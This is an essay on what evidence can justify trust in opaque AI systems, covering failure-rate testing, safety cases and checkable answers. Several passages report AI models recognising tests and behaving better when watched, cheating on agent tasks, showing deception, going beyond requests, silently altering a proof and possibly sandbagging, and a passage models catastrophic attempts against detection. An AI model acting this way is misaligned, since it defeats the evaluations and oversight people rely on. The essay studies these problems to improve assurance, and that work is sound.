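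Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Ortmann argues that people can rely on an opaque system without trusting it or anyone who understands it, as long as good empirical tests have established its reliability for the task and the researchers who ran those tests deserve trust. This seems a good answer for proteins, because laboratories can measure structures without using the network. Where no one can check the outputs independently, testers have little evidence that the system is reliable.

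Even AlphaFold's record covers only part of its output. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) observes that AlphaFold generates untested predictions without revealing the principles behind its success. The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It defends the first two, so it must accept that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque.

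### How many clean trials are enough?

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust in it, and that interpretability is neither. Shen treats an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers it uses as part of the input. Trusting the system then means predicting whether it will keep a contract, as Jacovi and colleagues define the term. Someone who can run the model on any data and any task can measure directly whether it does by testing it, without looking inside.

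Shen argues that looking inside a complex model is not enough, because theory often misses what happens in practice. Programmers test code they have already proved correct, and doctors want clinical trials even for a drug with a convincing mechanism. He accepts that internal knowledge can be enough for very simple models, and that testing can take enormous effort.

His argument that a good track record is enough assumes that the tester has plenty of examples of the cases that matter. If those cases aren't available before the system goes into use, the tester has to reason from substitutes. Even with perfect examples, testing for rare failures takes very many trials, as a short calculation shows.

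Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find a 95% upper bound on $p$, take the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

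The rule of three says that $n$ trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, a clean run of $n$ trials would happen less than 5% of the time. A hundred clean trials give an upper bound of about 3%, and three thousand give 0.1%. For a bound of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials.

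Personal experience is a poor guide to rare errors. A hundred uses without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, which is almost thirty times a rate of one in a thousand.

A popular chatbot may answer three million questions in a day, so its developer may have enough trials to support a bound of one in a million on the failure rate. But an answer counts as a success only if someone would have noticed a failure. Three million unchecked answers do not support that bound, however few complaints the developer received.

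Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than three centuries.

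Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One was to fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate from the improving failure rate, but this also required far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on each output. Calculating the reliability of the combined system then meant assuming that the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that assumption. Confirming it for extremely rare failures would require the same impossible amount of testing.

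Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees the system run for $x$ hours without failing. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing:

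$$P = \frac{x}{x+t}$$

Setting $t = x$ gives one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the assessor should expect about an even chance of one in the next thousand.

Evidence from other sources can improve on this, and computational reliabilists would point to expert knowledge and good design. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence and found it too weak to support claims about extremely rare failures. An assessor who is confident of a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a few thousand hours of testing must have been nearly as confident before the tests began. A system may be that reliable, but testing before use cannot show it.

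### When the record stops being a guide

The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails most simply when conditions change. Shen describes how developers of early medical models tested them on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, although IBM made exaggerated claims for it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local clinicians' best judgment. Disagreeing with clinicians is not always a mistake, but the American record did not establish how useful the system would be elsewhere.

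Updates can have the same effect. When a developer retrains a model, the new version has different weights and may fail in different situations, so the old version's clean trials are only indirect evidence about it.

A record can also mislead because the system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. More tests of the same kind would have lengthened the cars' record without showing how much they polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

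For this to happen, a model has to be able to tell tests from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In the same year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The two results measure different things, because Needham and colleagues asked the models directly and Anthropic counted unprompted remarks. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in its activations.

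There is evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's chain of thought often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered how much of this awareness the reasoning showed, the model took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not think it is being tested.

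Larger samples do not solve this problem. If a model misbehaves at one rate when it recognises a test and at another when it does not, extra recognisable tests improve only the estimate of the first rate, while the second is the one that matters to users. Shen's assumption that a model always gives the same output for the same input does not help either, because a recognisable test is a different input from the real task.

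In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are a good reason to choose one model over another for similar work, and to avoid leaving Gemini 3.8 Flash unsupervised on it. But even the lowest rate isn't negligible, since a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a thousand similar tasks a day should expect it to cheat on about eight of them.

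It is harder to say how the models would behave on other kinds of task. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, but a user whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20%. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, and the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations in which it cheats would be about 11%. Repeating the same 25 scenarios thousands of times would not lower that bound, because only new scenarios add evidence about untested situations.

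## Why rest trust on design and checks instead of faith?

A track record cannot rule out rare failures or failures in untried situations, so people who rely on an AI system need other evidence too. Lift passengers are in a similar position. Most of them could not explain the brakes and have no idea how often this lift has failed. Riding in it is still reasonable, because engineers built the brakes to a known standard and an inspector can close the lift. The case for treating AI in the same way runs as follows:

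1. People's trust follows cues, such as agreement and confident wording, that can stay the same while a system's reliability changes.
2. People who use a system that outperforms them cannot follow its mechanism and cannot judge many of its answers.
3. Facts about how developers built a system, and about how it did in independent checks, can be evidence of its trustworthiness even for users who understand neither the system nor the checks.
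4. Trust is warranted only if it depends on trustworthiness.
5. Users should therefore base their trust on such facts, and hold it back where the facts are missing.

"Faith" here means trust without evidence of this kind. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has a precedent in computer security. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that no buyer of a complex product can understand it alone, so evaluation schemes such as the Common Criteria give buyers structured evidence from third parties. But the premise is only that such facts *can* be evidence. How much evidence they provide about a given AI system depends on what its developers were able to build in and what the checkers were able to find. For some systems, the argument may give users little reason for trust.

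### Bryson's view that nobody should trust AI

Joanna Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), argues that nobody should trust AI. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises, and says AI is not a peer because it is a set of techniques for building software. More importantly, she thinks nobody should *need* to trust it. Engineers can build AI systems so that people know how likely they are to perform their task, and can hold the humans responsible to account when the systems cause damage.

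Bryson argues that complexity does not excuse developers from accountability. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why, even though their employees' brains are harder to inspect than any software. She wants developers to log their code, data and hardware, document their tests and monitor the system in use. If it causes damage, she thinks they should be liable unless they can prove they took these steps. She also opposes making AI systems legal persons, because companies could then shift their obligations onto an entity that no punishment can deter.

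Her claim that nobody *can* trust AI depends on her definition of trust, since many people are willing to depend on AI. Her claim about need is more substantial, but it assumes that people can find out how likely a system is to fail, and they can't learn this about rare failures from any feasible amount of testing. Her example of good accountability is the driverless car. After each fatal accident, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. A log of a large language model's activations would not explain its behavior to investigators in the same way. Liability gives companies a motive to be careful, but it applies only after the harm, so a patient must still decide whether to depend on a chatbot's advice.

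### What "design" can mean for a trained system

Nobody designs a neural network the way engineers design a lift, which looks like a serious problem for the whole argument. An engineer chooses a brake because it will stop a falling cabin, and can calculate the force it needs. Training produces a network's mechanism without anyone choosing it.

Developers do make many other choices. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because test flights don't crash. An AI developer can change the training to limit what a model knows about biological weapons, or consider, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning will be harder to read. Developers also write ordinary software around the model that controls which files it can open and which actions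 need a person's approval. If that software has no flaws the model can exploit, a block on payments works however the model reasons. These design choices are therefore better evidence of what a system is able to do than of what the model inside it will try to do.

Design can extend to the model itself if developers use only models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program with a secret proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

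A defendant can check whether the court applied these rules correctly, and can object that they count his sex against him. Rudin's case is strongest for data already in meaningful categories, such as age and number of offences, where she denies that readable models must be less accurate. But no comparably short list of rules can translate a novel or write software. For the systems that users understand least, her advice amounts mainly to asking whether the task needs such a system.

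A more ambitious proposal is to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification or its chance of failing is below some bound.

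For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the specification might be that blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level. A pump that never delivered insulin could meet that specification while the patient died of high blood sugar. The standard objection to specifications is that they may omit something that matters, as this one does, and no proof can reveal the omission because a proof takes the specification as given.

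In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection to the world model. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the model describes it correctly. He doubts that anyone will soon have models of human bodies or societies good enough to prove strong guarantees about the threats that people worry about most. A simple bound shows how much this matters:

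$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proved limit on the chance of breaking the specification, $p_{\text{model}}$ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and $p_{\text{spec}}$ is the chance of harm that the specification allows. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but the world model has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the bound is slightly over 1%, and a tighter proof would hardly improve it. AI systems have become good at writing proofs, which makes $\varepsilon$ easier to reduce, but people still have to judge the other two terms. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for world models that include their own uncertainty. The approach looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood settings, such as a controller for a single machine.

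Most chatbot developers settle for a public description of how they want a model to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Nobody could prove that a model meets these documents, so they are not specifications in Dalrymple's sense. But they let outsiders point out when a model has done something its developer promised it would not do, whereas a company without such a document can describe almost any behaviour as intended.

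Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec don't show that training achieved the intended behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the description. In the October revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI removed much of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but two testers are more likely to disagree about whether a reply showed good judgment than about whether it broke a specific rule.

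### Safety cases

Someone has to combine a system's design decisions, test results and the assumptions behind them into a reason to think the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument that does this for a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the practice to AI. In their framework, developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including the people and software around the models, and where they will deploy it. They list the outcomes they consider unacceptable and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights. Then they divide the system into parts and estimate the risk, first from each part acting alone and then from the parts acting together.

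Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that developers can use to make the case that an AI system is safe, and compare them to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness, in a narrower sense than fitness for a task). Or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference), as a credible AI adviser might one day vouch for another system. They expected developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as models became more capable.

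Google DeepMind's case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is a real example of an inability argument. The *claim* is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The *argument* is that the model would need both stealth on a level with the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances), and that it lacks at least one of these. The *evidence* is mainly that the model did poorly on test tasks that stand in for these abilities.

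The remaining step is *challenge*, in which other people look for ways the argument might fail. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months challenging DeepMind's argument. They questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything, because the changes went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop them.

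These examples weaken DeepMind's premise but do not refute it. Both were accidents, and a model deliberately causing such a failure might still need stealth to get its change approved. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which they set because DeepMind's paper had not defined the term. The reviewers' assessment of the tests is harder to answer. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They also criticised the lack of proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, because deliberate underperformance would undermine the evidence on both abilities.

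Reviewers can also find that a conclusion is right but poorly supported. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

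The arithmetic of safety cases is demanding. Suppose a model has failed every test of some dangerous ability, and its developer concludes that it is safe to release. Following Clymer and colleagues, that conclusion needs at least four further premises:

- the testers thought of the strategies that matter
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing
- the testers' extra training would have brought out any hidden ability
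- the model will not acquire the ability after release

If each premise has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

The model may be safe even if a premise is false, but this argument supports the conclusion only to about 81%. Independence matters less than one might expect, because the probability that four premises at 95% are all true is at least 80% however they are related, and at most 95%, if they are all true or all false together. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the risk of catastrophe. Meeting that limit with this argument alone would require about 99.975% certainty in each of the four premises, if they are independent, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence in the testers' imagination.

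Developers can do better by adding safeguards that each suffice alone. If two independent safeguards each fail 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time. But if the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail 2.5% of the time. The links between premises therefore need as much scrutiny as the premises. For instance, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate claim that the model could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment. The claim is needed because the model's good results in that assessment would otherwise count for little.

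A safety case can also become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force plane. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. Drawing on his review, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would read alongside the developer's case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and would rather have developers keep a single case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

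### A check has to be able to stop a release

Suppose one in ten of a company's new models is unsafe, and that its tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones and pass all the safe ones. If the company releases only the models that pass, about 2% of released models will be unsafe. If it releases every model, the figure stays at 10%, and users who feel reassured by the testing are mistaken. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

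OpenAI provided a clearer case in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI's public Model Spec already called for honesty while the company was training the model, so the document alone did not make the model honest. The tests revealed the gap, and OpenAI acted on the results at some commercial cost.

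The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of how many faults those tests miss. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and set the standard for passing them.

A test that applies only before public release would also do nothing about harm from a model used inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model it had no plans to release. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions, not as one that had failed a check.

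The power to stop matters after deployment too. Clymer and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly attempts something catastrophic, with a chance $s$ of succeeding and a chance $c$ of being caught each time. If the developer withdraws all its systems the first time it catches one, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model succeeds first is

$$\frac{s}{s+c}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, and the developer stops the model at the first detected attempt, the model has about a 5% chance of ever succeeding. If the developer uses the same monitoring but only records each detected attempt and lets the model continue, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues add that a model might learn from undetected attempts, which would make both figures too low.

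### Does this only move the faith elsewhere?

A user who relies on a safety case has to trust the people who wrote it, the people who reviewed it and the company that promised to act on it. Critics can fairly say that this replaces faith in a machine with faith in engineers and institutions. Nobody can avoid that trust by checking everything personally. Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration in the 1980s that behaviour could be hidden in software below the level that people inspect. Thompson hid it in the compiler, the program that turns readable code into something a computer can run, so reading a program's code would not reveal it.

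The reply is that people can divide, test and withdraw their trust in institutions in ways they cannot with an opaque model. Different people can be responsible for the training, the tests and the decision to release, so users don't have to depend on one party for everything. Others can check their work without understanding the model's internals, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer. Dykstra adds that people who sign off on something can face questions and sanctions.

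This works only if the institutions give others something to examine. Dykstra calls an incomplete understanding "accountable" if it has a definite scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, and a responsible person. The remaining unknowns must also be visible, someone must be able to act on what is known, and someone must keep the understanding current as the system changes. A company that says only that its model "passed rigorous testing" meets none of these conditions, and trusting it would be faith in the sense the critics mean. Outside reviewers can also fail, particularly if they depend on the company they are reviewing.

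Withdrawing an assurance is the hardest part to get right, because the people who gave it seldom want to retract it. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring a system after release and revoke its certification as soon as evidence undermines the safety case. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", without an auditor forcing it to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, although the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change gave anyone who followed the rating a reason to trust the models slightly less, even if they had never seen one misbehave.

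## When can an answer be checked without knowing how it was reached?

Safety cases and outside reviews help people decide how far to trust a system. People don't need to make that decision when anyone can check the answer itself. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors. The problem is so hard that online encryption depends on it, but checking a proposed solution takes little more than multiplying the factors together. The check works whether the factors came from a person or a neural network, even if the source is dishonest.

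Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes the similar problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do in a moment. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and the class of quickly solvable problems P. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

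Checks like this sometimes work only for positive answers. If a system reports that no such group of friends exists, there is no list of names to check, and nobody knows a short check that works in general for that answer. A user could confirm every group the system finds and still not know how often it wrongly reports that none exists.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that is cheap, simple and almost certain to catch a mistake. Suppose a system multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices) $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and returns a table $C$ as the product. To test whether $AB = C$, choose a random list $r$ of $n$ zeros and ones, each equally likely, and compare

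$$A(Br) \quad \text{with} \quad Cr$$

If $C$ is right, the two always match. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has at least one entry $d_{ij}$ that isn't zero. The test passes only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, including the $i$-th:

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}\, r_k$$

Whatever the other random digits are, changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes this total by $d_{ij}$, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most one half. The chance that it passes twenty rounds, each with a fresh random list, is at most $2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million.

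For example, suppose $A$ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and $B$ has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns a matrix $C$ with 51 instead of 50. With $r = (0, 1)$, $A(Br)$ is (22, 50) and $Cr$ is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. The check also misses the error with $(0, 0)$ but catches it with $(1, 1)$, so a random choice among these four vectors misses it half the time.

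Freivalds' test never multiplies two matrices together. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about six billion. Better multiplication methods exist, but for very large matrices they still require more work than the test. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the work of multiplying must grow roughly as $n^{9/4}$, while the work of the test grows only as $n^2$. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the OpenAI result in detail.

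The one-half bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one chosen to deceive the tester. That makes it much stronger than a clean track record, which supports conclusions only about cases like those already tested. The one condition is that the system must not have access to the random digits in advance, because it could then often construct a wrong product that passed every round.

### Proof checkers

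A mathematical proof is also meant to be easier to check than to find, but checking a long one by hand can take experts years. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its software, or an AI system, fills in every step that a human author would leave to the reader. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof of hundreds of pages, to show why this saves so much work. People only have to check that the Lean version of the statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

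The system that found the proof can be unreliable, or even dishonest, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow. Trust then rests mostly on the kernel, which can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

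Using several checkers is still worthwhile, since a false proof would then pass only if every checker had a flaw that let it through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional proof-checking kernels. Claude models had written one of these, con-leche, along with a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

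The kernel can't detect when a formal statement fails to express the intended claim. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean's ordinary arithmetic for natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this to write a misleading version of the conjecture in which the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. He then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6. Because he planted the defect, the experiment doesn't show how often such defects occur by accident. Proofs about an AI system's own behaviour have the same weakness, since they too establish only the statement that someone wrote down.

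### The AI-written proofs of 2026

These limits matter more now that AI systems write proofs faster than people can read them. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For large matrices, both are sums of enormous numbers of products, but there is a shortcut for computing the determinant. The proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent.

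According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix by additions and multiplications takes at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps for large $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ (taking logarithms to base 2), and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ however large $k$ is. So no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

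*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's comes with about 440,000. No mathematician had gone through the proofs when they came out, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean certificates establish correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. A sceptic still has to confirm that the Lean definitions of a permanent, a circuit and its size are the usual ones, but doesn't have to read all 73,000 lines.

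"Checked in Lean" can mean less than this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The blog also warns that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on the papers with Lean code. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends, which include comparing the formal statement with a trusted version, confirming that the proof proves that statement, and running an independent kernel.

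A valid Lean proof is also only weak evidence that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof.

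Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. The mismatches matter most to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because the kernel may never have checked it.

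For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, people have checked the argument too. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers have at most a modest advantage on most random inputs, as measured by the number of times the computer reads the input. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed the proof before understanding it, because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written their own exposition. It added little to the certainty that the theorem is true, but it helps other people learn why it is true and use the ideas elsewhere.

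### Weaker checks

Most answers are not theorems, and programmers usually check code with tests, which compare its output with the right output on chosen inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, so tests cover almost none of them. Unlike Freivalds' test, they don't guarantee at least a 50% chance of catching an error. Tests also miss faults they weren't written to detect. In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the passing code, none of it was ready to use as it was. Newer models write much better code, but tests still miss the same kinds of fault.

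Checking a scientific prediction requires experiments, which take far more resources than the prediction and can themselves be hard to interpret. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using software to identify the products from X-ray patterns. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The software had checked the products too leniently.

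Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but each result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose two systems forecast many events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one always forecasts 70% while the other always forecasts 80%. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average advantage would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 questions had resolved, and waiting for that is impractical when the forecasts are about the 2050s.

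Open-ended advice may be impossible to score. A government that follows an AI system's energy plan, for example, never sees what the alternative would have brought. Long courses of action are even harder to check. An agent that manages a company's computers for a month takes thousands of steps, and each can look reasonable while together they leave the company vulnerable. Some of the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

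### Human approval as a check

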